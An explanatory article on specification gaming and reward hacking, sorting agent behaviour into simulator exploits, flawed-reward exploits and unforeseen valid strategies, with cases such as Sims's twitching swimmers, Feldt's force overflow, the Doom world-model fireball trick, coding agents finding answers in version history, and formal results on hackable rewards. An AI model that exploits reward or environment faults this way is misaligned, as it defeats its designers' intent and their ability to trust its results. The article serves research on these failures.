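# Simulator exploits, flawed rewards and unforeseen valid strategies: how to tell them apart and what each says about danger

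## What a designer specifies and how an agent can depart from it

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Researchers use the term mostly for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and many of them use "reward hacking" for the same thing. Both terms cover behaviour with different causes. A simulated robot may pass through a wall because the simulator computes collisions badly, or it may collect points for something nobody meant to reward. Some behaviour that looks like cheating is a sound idea that nobody had thought of, and so is not specification gaming. Telling these cases apart requires knowing fairly exactly what the designer wrote down and what the designer only had in mind.

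### States, actions, dynamics and reward

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) summarises the usual textbook form, in which time runs in separate steps. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. One step later the agent receives a reward and the environment is in a new state. The dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and the agent's action. They may involve chance, so the same push on the same box may move it a different distance each time. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state.

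Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write the arrangement as a Markov decision process, $\langle S, A, T, r, H\rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The dynamics are $T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The function $r$ attaches a number to each state, and $H$ is how many steps an episode lasts. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average total reward:

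$$J(\pi; r, T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t)\right]$$

The average is over randomness in both the dynamics and the policy. The sum matters because an action that earns no reward now may make later reward possible. The formula has no term for what the designer intended, so two policies with the same $J$ are equally good for the purposes of training, even if the designer who wrote $r$ would find one of them unacceptable.

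### Two substitutions

The true objective is what the designer wants, including the absence of side effects the designer would object to. The reward the designer implements is nearly always a stand-in for it, called the proxy reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives two reasons for using a stand-in. Sometimes success is too rare for an agent to learn from, as in the dungeon game NetHack, where researchers reward the game score because wins are so uncommon. Sometimes success is hard to put into a formula, as with a suitably polite tone in conversation. The paper illustrates the difference between the two with a cleaning robot whose owner wants everything put where it belongs, but whose reward depends on how much clutter is visible. The robot could do very well by hiding things under the table.

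The dynamics are often a stand-in too. A robot that learns by falling over thousands of times is cheaper to train in software, so the designer builds a training environment, typically a simulator, to represent the target environment, where the behaviour is ultimately meant to work. The designer therefore makes two substitutions, the reward and the simulator, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

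One error can also conceal the other, as the main example in *Inverse Reward Design* shows. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her proxy reward on maps of grass and dirt, where it produces the behaviour she wants. The robot later meets lava. Her true objective would penalise lava heavily, but her proxy doesn't penalise it because the maps had none, so the robot drives straight in. No test of behaviour on the training maps could have exposed the fault in the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward, and trust it only in the kind of environment for which the designer wrote it. In a small grid world, an agent that combined this reasoning with cautious planning avoided the lava.

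### A warehouse robot

In this invented example, a designer trains a robot in a simulated warehouse to carry parcels to the exit, where a scanner reads them. The designer wants parcels delivered in the real warehouse, but the proxy reward is one point per scan. The table gives the totals over one shift for four strategies that training might find.

| Strategy | Reward in the simulator | Reward in the real building | Real deliveries |
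|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary carrying | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Passing through a thin wall, thanks to a collision error | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescanning one parcel | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Sliding parcels down an unused ramp | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Let $\tilde r$ and $\tilde T$ be the designer's proxy reward and simulated dynamics, and let $r^*$ and $T^*$ be the true objective and the dynamics of the real building. The columns for simulator reward, real reward and real deliveries are then $J(\pi;\tilde r,\tilde T)$, $J(\pi;\tilde r,T^*)$ and $J(\pi;r^*,T^*)$. Only the environment changes between the first and second columns, and only the objective changes between the second and third, from the proxy to the true one.

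The wall strategy fails the environment comparison because it earns 30 points in the simulation and none in a building where the wall is solid. It is a dynamics exploit, a strategy that succeeds because the environment permits something its designer assumed was impossible. It relies on a simulation error, a feature of the simulated world that the target environment lacks.

Rescanning passes the environment comparison because it works just as well on the real scanner, which also counts the same parcel a hundred times. It fails the reward comparison because it earns a hundred points for one delivery. Rescanning is therefore a reward exploit, a strategy that earns high proxy reward because the proxy reward doesn't match the true objective. This mismatch is called reward misspecification.

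The ramp passes both comparisons because it works in the target environment and serves the true objective. Since the designer did not expect it, it is an unforeseen valid strategy. Its row has the same pattern as the row for ordinary carrying, with better numbers, and no column records the designer's surprise. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) also treat surprise as a fact about the experimenter's expectations.

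Training has access only to the left-hand column, so it will select rescanning. If the designer makes the scanner count each parcel only once, the wall strategy wins instead. The ramp, the only good strategy among them, wins only after someone also repairs the collision code.

The two comparisons are an illustration, not a published definition. Filling in the middle column requires trying the strategy in the real building or predicting fairly reliably what would happen there. The right-hand column is only as accurate as the designer's account of what matters. If the ramp ended in a corridor where people walk, the count of twenty deliveries would overstate the strategy's value, and the strategy might belong with the reward exploits instead. A strategy can also fail both comparisons.

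The environment comparison can also miss a designer's mistake about the real building. Suppose the designer believes the wall is solid, but the real wall has a gap behind the shelving and the simulator, built from a laser survey, reproduces it. Going through the gap is still a dynamics exploit, yet it earns 30 points in both environments. The gap is an unmodelled real feature, meaning one that the target environment has but the designer did not take into account. A drop in reward when the agent leaves the simulator is good evidence of a simulation error, but the absence of a drop does not show that the designer understood the building.

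### How researchers have sorted the cases

Published classifications have sometimes kept these categories apart and sometimes merged them. Lehman and colleagues kept them apart. They collected stories from digital evolution, in which a program copies, varies and selects candidate solutions according to a score, the fitness function, that plays the part of the reward. Out of 90 submissions they chose 32 anecdotes, which fell roughly into four clusters:

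- misspecified fitness functions, where the experimenters' score differed from what they wanted;
- unintended debugging, where evolution exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware;
- exceeded expectations, which they describe as legitimate solutions that go beyond what the experimenter had foreseen;
- convergence with biology.

Apart from biology, the clusters roughly match the last three rows of the warehouse table, but individual anecdotes can be harder to sort. In one, an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed all the atoms on the same point in space. After the physicists patched their energy model, the search produced results that broke another physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues file the story under misspecified fitness functions, which is reasonable because the energy model supplied the score. Under the warehouse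 comparisons, it would count as a simulation error, because real carbon atoms cannot share a point. Either label is defensible when the same code serves as both physics and score.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, combined examples from several such collections into a master list, which she announced in 2018 under the title *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She puts reinforcement learning agents that hack the reward and evolutionary algorithms that game the fitness function in one category. She concedes that the category is "somewhat vague" and limits it to clear hacks, excluding solutions that are merely poor.

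The merger became explicit two years later, when the list had grown to around 60 examples. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gave the definition with which this section began and used "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. On that reading, a simulator bug is a mistake in the specification, and a robot that exploits it is gaming the specification just as much as one that exploits its reward. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption about how the world works, and that designers make false assumptions about real systems too, for instance that the software running a city's traffic has no security holes. They also distinguish reward tampering, in which an agent changes the mechanism that computes or stores the reward instead of doing what it rewards.

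In the same post, Krakovna and colleagues put valid strategies on a spectrum with exploits of flawed rewards. At one end is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. At the other end is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move startled experts and proved pivotal. They write that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, which is true of the behaviour alone. Once somebody states the true objective, the two are easy to separate, because the red block is not on the blue one and AlphaGo won the game.

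*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, presents 26 anecdotes in five overlapping groups: superhuman performance, gaming the training signal, breaking the intended constraints of the environment, the same failures in large pretrained models, and scientific discovery. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms and sort cases by how they would be fixed. They class a case as a flawed reward if the fix would generally be a new reward, and as an exploited environment if it would usually be a change to the environment. They call the boundary between these two classes "necessarily fuzzy".

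One of Dharna and colleagues' cases shows how much their classification depends on the remedy. Researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled their units, and the game's built-in opponent program then took over and fought competently on their behalf. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary rules, so Dharna and colleagues class the case as an exploited environment. They say they would have classed it as a flawed reward if the team had instead penalised the agents for the handover. Sorting cases this way is sensible for an engineer deciding what to fix, but it is much less useful for prediction, because the label depends on a choice somebody made after the behaviour occurred. The same problem applies to box surfing, a trick from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments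 that Dharna and colleagues also class as an exploited environment.

Current work on language models still uses "reward hacking" broadly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines it as earning high reward without completing the intended task, and applies the term to coding agents that find the finished answer in a project's version history, which the exercise's creators had failed to remove. The reward depends on tests that a correct fix would also pass, and the leftover history is a fault in the environment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, keeps the term but treats exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases and manipulating the environment in which code runs as distinct mechanisms. It advises against pooling them into a single rate.

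### New actuators

The broad term is adequate for judging whether a task specification was sound, but it may be too broad for deciding what a trained agent should be allowed to do next. An actuator is any means by which an agent can change its environment, such as a motor, a software tool or a permission. In the textbook picture, the set of actions is fixed. *Foundations of computational agents*, for example, describes a learning agent as given its possible states and the set of actions it can carry out. In practice, owners add to that set by giving the agent new actuators, such as a gripper, a web browser or access to a payment account.

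In the notation above, a new actuator enlarges $A$. The dynamics then have to cover actions that weren't available before, and the agent can reach states that never came up in training, while the proxy reward often stays the same. Alice's reward worked well until the robot met lava. A new tool can similarly bring an agent to states its reward doesn't account for, even when the terrain hasn't changed.

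A list of actuators also doesn't determine everything an agent can do. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues report, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and they expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushing. The search algorithm found a way for the arm to strike a small box so that the impact forced the fingers open and left the box firmly held.

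Suppose the warehouse owner gives the robot a key to the service doors and permission to edit the inventory database. So far, the robot might have passed through the simulated wall, rescanned one parcel, or used the ramp. Does knowing which of these it did help the owner predict what it will do with the key and the database, and especially, does any one of them suggest a greater risk of harm than the others?

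## Exploiting faults in the environment's dynamics

The faults behind dynamics exploits are often tiny, like the collision error that let the warehouse robot through a thin wall. A physics engine may be accurate for nearly every movement a robot would ordinarily make and wrong only for one unusual twitch, which a programmer might never see in a thousand ordinary runs. Training can still produce a robot that moves entirely by repeating that twitch.

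Search algorithms find faults in a simulator through selection: they try many strategies, keep the ones that score well and make variations of them. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 happens on a fault that doubles its score, and every candidate leaves copies in proportion to its score. The ratio of exploiting to ordinary candidates then doubles each generation, and after 14 generations the exploiters are in the majority. Further variation refines the exploit, since a candidate that triggers the fault twice a second will usually outscore one that triggers it once. Reinforcement learning also favours exploits, because it makes actions that preceded a high reward more likely, whatever the reason for the reward. In either case, the simulator's average accuracy offers little protection, because training concentrates on the situations where the score is highest, including any in which the simulator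 errs in the agent's favour.

### Energy from nowhere

Most physics simulators advance time in small steps. The simplest way to compute a step is explicit Euler integration, which treats an object's velocity and acceleration at the start of the step as constant until the end. Real objects change speed continuously, so every step introduces a small error. When an object swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, the error always adds energy.

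Let the weight have position $x$, velocity $v$ and mass 1, and let the spring have no friction. The spring pulls the weight back with acceleration $-\omega^2 x$, where $\omega$ is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. With a time step $h$, explicit Euler computes

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n .$$

The weight's energy is $E = \tfrac12(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, which would stay constant on a real frictionless spring. Putting the new position and velocity into that formula gives

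$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac12\left[(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2\right] = \left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right) E_n .$$

Multiplying out the squares produces two cross terms, $-2h\omega^2 x_n v_n$ and $+2h\omega^2 x_n v_n$, which cancel. This leaves the old energy plus a positive multiple of it, so the energy grows by the same factor at every step, wherever the weight is. With a frequency of 10 and a step of 0.01 seconds, the factor is 1.01. Over 100 steps, or one simulated second, it compounds to about 2.7. The table uses the same step and varies the frequency.

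| Frequency (radians per second) | Energy factor per step | Energy factor after 100 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0001 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 1.25 | about 4.9 billion |

Karl Sims ran into this kind of error in the 1990s, in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, recount. He was trying to evolve virtual creatures that could swim. They were made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling the torque at their joints. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

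The formula explains why the swimmers exploited the error by twitching small parts rapidly. The error per step grows with the square of the frequency, so a rapid twitch gains a great deal of energy while a slow stroke gains almost none, and small parts are presumably the easiest to shake fast. The formula does not give the energy the swimmers actually gained, because it assumes a frictionless spring, whereas water slowed the swimmers and their joints supplied power.

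Halving the time step to 0.005 seconds doubles the computation but only reduces the energy growth over one second, at frequency 10, from a factor of 2.7 to about 1.65. A better fix is to compute the new velocity first and use it to move the weight. The energy then fluctuates around the correct value instead of climbing, provided the time step is short compared with the period of the swing.

Collisions between objects are another source of free energy. When Sims selected for jumping, creatures evolved that knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a particular way, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Nick Cheney's team found another collision exploit while evolving the shapes of soft robots. To save computation, their simulator set its time step according to the number of cells in a robot's body, with finer steps for larger bodies on the assumption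 that they were less stable. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and so were simulated in very coarse steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The physics engine then pushed the cells out again, and these pushes made the robots vibrate across the ground.

The size of the push depends on the length of the time step. A foot moving downwards at one metre per second travels a millimetre in a thousandth of a second, but two centimetres in a fiftieth. Many engines push an object back in proportion to how deeply it has sunk, like a spring with stiffness $k$, so a foot at depth $d$ gains energy $\tfrac12 k d^2$ on the way out. A real foot would have lost that energy on the way in, but the simulated foot reached that depth within a single time step, without meeting any resistance. Under this rule, doubling the time step doubles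 the depth and quadruples the energy gained.

Cheney's robots could also affect how accurately the simulator computed the physics, because the accuracy depended on their body size. His team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step. Any simulator that saves computation by adjusting its precision to what the agent does is vulnerable to the same problem.

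### Overflowing numbers and crashing opponents

Some faults have nothing to do with physics. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the gear that slows aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Feldt expected the algorithm to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

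Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. In some solutions, the force when the hook caught the cable was too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does. A force of zero meant no stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot, and therefore a perfect score. A real aircraft would have been hit by the enormous force. Lehman and colleagues write that the episode proved useful because it led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

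In the same year, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network that could choose extremely distant squares. It evolved to open with such a move, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

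In both the carrier and tic-tac-toe cases, a number got too big and a program malfunctioned. Feldt's overflow occurred in a simulator that stood in for a real carrier, but the tic-tac-toe programs were the network's actual opponents, so its wins against them were real.

### Learned simulators

People wrote the simulator code in all of these cases. Increasingly, the simulator is a neural network, called a world model, that learns from recordings to predict what an agent would observe after each action. A world model has no physics code that people could read to find its faults. These faults tend to occur in situations that the recordings rarely cover.

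Ha and Schmidhuber gave the best-known demonstration in *World Models* (2018). They used a version of the video game Doom in which the agent must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters, entirely in a simulated game made of these predictions, before putting it into the actual game.

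In early experiments, the controller learned movements that sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing, and that made a fireball vanish if one began to form. The real game does not work this way. The world model only approximated the game, and even got the number of monsters wrong. The controller had found movements that triggered the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber note that their controller had an unusual advantage because it received the world model's hidden internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

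Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the world model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness in each prediction. At a low temperature, the model nearly always produces the most likely continuation, while at a high temperature, fireballs may swerve and the agent may die for no visible reason. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each over 100 runs of the actual game. The figures after the ± sign give the spread.

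| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the actual game |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the controller scored almost perfectly in training but did no better than random play in the actual game. The monsters in the model never shot, whatever the agent did, because the model could not switch to a future in which a fireball appeared. The controller therefore had nothing to exploit or learn. In the fireball trick, by contrast, training had to find the particular movements that made fireballs vanish. Scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to watch the agent's behaviour.

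At 1.15 the controller instead does better in the real game than in the harder, noisier one where it trained. At 1.30 the extra noise lowers the average score, although the results vary less.

A theoretical paper has since asked whether a sufficiently good world model would be immune. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares two sets of dynamics, $T$ and $T'$, under one reward. It calls the pair exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

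$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The simulated and real warehouses are such a pair, because passing through the wall scores 30 in the simulator and 0 in the real building, while ordinary carrying scores 10 in both. The definition concerns only how strategies rank, so a simulator that doubled every score would be inaccurate but still safe to train in.

The paper proves that when policies can vary smoothly, a world model that fails to distinguish a better policy from a worse one must also prefer the worse policy in some other pair. This leaves aside the useless case in which every policy scores the same. If some tiny adjustment to a policy raises its score in the model but lowers it in reality, the model prefers the worse of the two versions. If no such adjustment exists for any policy, the model and reality must rank all policies identically, including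 ties.

The proof shows that reversals exist, but not that training will find a damaging one, and the paper concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice. It therefore also bounds their size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability at any step. If an agent effectively looks $H$ steps ahead, no reversal can be larger than about $H^2\delta$ in both rankings at once. For $\delta = 0.001$, this bound is 0.1 out of a possible total of 10 at a horizon of 10 steps, and 10 out of 100 at a horizon of 100 steps. A model that is safe enough for short plans can therefore be unreliable for long ones.

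Recent robot experiments are consistent with this. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies inside a video world model, which generates the camera images that should follow each movement of a robot arm. Their training curves show that success in the world model could keep rising while success in a conventional robot simulator, used for evaluation, lagged behind. The gap was therefore between two artificial environments. *WoVR* attributes it to two causes. The model builds each prediction on its own earlier predictions, so errors accumulate. And as the policy changes, it does things that the model's training data did not contain.

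Jiang and colleagues also tested on physical robots. On a Franka arm, with 30 attempts at each of three tasks, a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded 51.1 per cent of the time. Further training with an earlier world-model method, *WMPO* (2025), raised this to 64.5 per cent, and their own method raised it to 80.0 per cent. On a less precise arm the figures were 15.5, 18.9 and 28.9 per cent. Even the older method improved on imitation alone, despite whatever false successes it had learned from, so an exploitable simulator can still be worth using.

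*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a case with little exploitation. Its agent plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans after every step. When the agent swung up a two-part pendulum, its predicted returns were close to those it obtained. The paper suggests that this was probably due to the short horizon, and that replanning also helped. The result comes from only three training runs on one task, but the explanation agrees with the bound above.

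### The reality gap and its remedies

Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and how it performs on a real machine. Exploits cause only part of this gap. A controller that has learned a normal walk may stumble because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. In that case the simulator's error is incidental, whereas in a dynamics exploit training has found a strategy that depends on the error.

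Adding noise works against exploits because many of them depend on precise timing or position. Raising the temperature makes a world model's predictions more random, so its quirks become less dependable. In Ha and Schmidhuber's table, raising it from 0.10 to 1.15 increased the score in the actual game from 193 to 1,092. However, *WoVR+* (2026), a successor to the video-model work, warns that too much randomness in the robot's own actions can make a world model's false predictions worse. Random actions may take the robot into situations for which the model has no data.

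Domain randomization extends the idea to the simulator's settings. The designer trains the agent in many versions of the simulator, with different masses, friction and delays, so that a strategy relying on one exact value fails in most of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* names it as a typical treatment for the reality gap, along with system identification, which means fitting the simulator to measurements of the real machine. Randomization protects only against errors in whatever the designer thought to vary. If every version had used explicit Euler integration with a coarse time step, Sims's swimmers would have exploited the integration errors in all of them by twitching.

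A common precaution with learned simulators is to train an ensemble of world models separately and check where they disagree, since disagreement usually means that the data there were sparse. Training can then penalise the agent for entering those regions. However, models trained on the same recordings may also share a mistake, which this check would miss. *HaWMPO* (2026) takes a related approach for robot policies, estimating how reliable each imagined run is and giving doubtful runs less influence. This improved results on a standard set of simulated tasks, but the method relies on hand-designed warning signs, which the paper acknowledges may miss some kinds of error.

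All such filters need a threshold. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict threshold discards useful imagined experience, while a loose one lets in situations that the model cannot predict. A filter that keeps an agent in familiar situations also makes it less likely to find anything new, including good strategies its designer had not thought of.

The alternative is to correct the model. Jiang and colleagues do this by using the partly trained policy to collect new recordings partway through training. In a simulated comparison, training the world model on 2,500 recordings of the original policy led to an average success rate of 77.5 per cent. Replacing 1,000 of those with recordings of the partly trained policy, which showed situations it had begun to enter, raised the rate to 82.5 per cent.

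Where new recordings would be dangerous or expensive, people might correct the model by judging its predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing a person two runs predicted by the model and asking which is physically more realistic. In its maze example, one run reaches the goal in three steps by clipping through a wall, and the other takes seven steps along the corridors. If asked which run was better at the task, the person might well choose the three-step run and so reinforce the exploit. They would probably reject it if asked which was more realistic.

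In a test on ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent when they were concentrated where the model was uncertain, and to 93.2 per cent when they were spread evenly. A program that knew the true maze made the comparisons in place of human judges. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but not how an agent trained in it behaved. The result is encouraging for the repair of simple models, but it is little evidence yet about video models of real kitchens.

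### When the fault is in the target environment

These remedies are all meant to bring the simulator closer to the target or to keep the agent away from situations where the two differ. An obvious objection is that dynamics exploits aren't worth worrying about, because the real world doesn't have the numerical errors of Euler integration. On this view, an agent that depends on a simulator's mistake will fail harmlessly when it leaves the simulator, or at worst fall over, and its designer will fix the bug and try again.

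Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They acknowledge that such cases may seem amusing and irrelevant to a world "where there are no simulator bugs", but argue that the bug matters less than the "failure of abstraction" behind it. The designer overlooked a possibility, and could just as well overlook one in a city's traffic software. Few people would explicitly assume that such software has no security holes. More often the possibility has not occurred to them, and more complicated tasks have more such possibilities.

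The reply shows that designers' mistakes can still matter outside simulators, because a system may exploit real features they failed to model. But the objection holds for exploits that depend on simulation errors, so not every exploit found in a simulator is a warning about the real world. A metal copy of one of Sims's swimmers, for example, would twitch without moving forward.

Sims's free energy, the ground that Cheney's robots sank into, Feldt's overflow and the vanishing fireballs are all simulation errors, so exploits built on them don't work in the target. Exploits keep working if they rely on real features of the target that weren't modelled. The traffic software's security hole would be one such feature, and the way the tic-tac-toe programs stored the whole board was another. Circuits evolved on physical chips have also relied on properties of the chip and the room that no designer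 had considered.

Whether a bug is a simulation error or a real feature depends on whether the target environment shares it, not on the type of bug. Suppose the student had evolved the tic-tac-toe network against practice opponents that crashed on distant moves, then entered it in a tournament where the programs stored their boards more sensibly. The same opening move would have been an exploit of a simulation error, even though it relied on the same memory problem. The answer therefore also depends on what the designer takes the target to be. For Ha and Schmidhuber the target was itself a video game, and if somebody's aim is to get the highest score in the Atari game Q\*bert, a bug in Q\*bert is a real feature of the target.

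Whether the designer should be pleased is a separate question that depends on what the designer wanted. The distant move satisfied a student who only wanted to win the tournament, but not a teacher who hoped to see good play. A strategy that relies on a real feature the designer didn't model can therefore be a reward exploit or a strategy the designer is glad to have.

The usual remedies also work very differently on the two kinds of fault. Suppose a city trains its traffic controller in a simulator that runs an exact copy of the real routing software. The copy removes one class of simulation errors, but it also lets the controller find any security hole in the software during training, which a cruder simulator would have left out. Randomizing the weather and the number of cars would not make the controller less likely to use the hole, an ensemble of accurate models would all predict that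 it works, and the controller's score would not drop when the city switched it on.

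## Exploiting a flawed reward

A traffic controller can score well on real streets without doing its job. Suppose the city rewards it for every car that passes a sensor, and it learns to send cars round the block. Like the warehouse robot's rescanning, this detour is a reward exploit. It earns the proxy reward in the target environment, because real sensors count each extra pass, but it fails the true objective, because nobody gets home sooner. A more accurate simulator would not fix this, since the detour would still earn reward in it.

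### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such failures are possible at all. Their definition takes two reward functions in one environment, together with a set of policies the agent might adopt. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

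Let $J_1$ be the return under the proxy reward and $J_2$ the return under the true reward. Changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$. The definition of exploitable world models in the previous section has the same form, with two sets of dynamics in place of two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this pair of rewards is unhackable. To raise the proxy reward, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom, and the most it can neglect in exchange is the kitchen, so the total value to the owner never falls. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning just the attic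 and 0 for cleaning just the other two rooms, while the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2.

Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. The table gives average daily values for this case, using the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom.

| Policy | Proxy reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean the attic every day | 1 | 1 |
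| Clean the kitchen every day | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen every day, and the attic with 90 per cent probability | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Changing from the mixed policy to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 1.9 to 1. When the robot could only clean whole rooms, the proxy reward changed in steps of 1, which was enough to outweigh the loss of the kitchen. When the policy can use probabilities, the robot can give up cleaning the kitchen entirely for a slightly higher chance of cleaning the attic.

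The main theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, possibly at random. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, and neither gives every policy the same return, then they must rank all policies identically, including ties. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions. Every state must be reachable, and the reward at each step cannot depend on earlier history, but the dynamics can otherwise be arbitrary. The abstract describes the result as requiring one of the two rewards to be constant, which omits the case where they rank all policies identically.

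The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less if the designer discounts the future. Two reward functions put different weights on the same counts. By adjusting its probabilities slightly, a random policy can shift the counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two sets of weights favour exactly the same shifts, some small adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. The argument works for any set that contains a policy along with all its small variations. One such set consists of all policies that come close to the best possible proxy return, so a designer can't escape the theorem by training well.

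Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has a useful proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. It also shows that the conditions for this guarantee do not ensure a matching one for world models.

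*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that unhackability is "clearly too restrictive" as a standard for a reasonable proxy, and bases its own definition on proxies that correlate with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition "arguably too strict". One reason is its symmetry. A proxy for dishwashing counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes but solves climate change, though no agent would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Hackability also doesn't guarantee that training will find a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues note that when Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately imperfect proxies, reward hacking appeared in five of nine settings. The theorem therefore shows that nearly every proxy has a weakness, but not whether the weakness matters or how an agent would reach it.

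### Rewards that pay for going round in circles

Rewards for partial progress are a common source of exploits. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may never get there by trial and error, so designers add shaping rewards for steps in the right direction. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained this way and that learned to drive in circles. Riding towards the goal earned a reward and riding away from it carried no penalty, so every circle added to the total reward.

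Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the finish. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, moving ten metres closer earns 10 points and moving ten metres back loses 10. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains the effect by dividing a loop into a path out and a path back. Shaping subtracts on the way back whatever it added on the way out, so the loop earns no extra reward.

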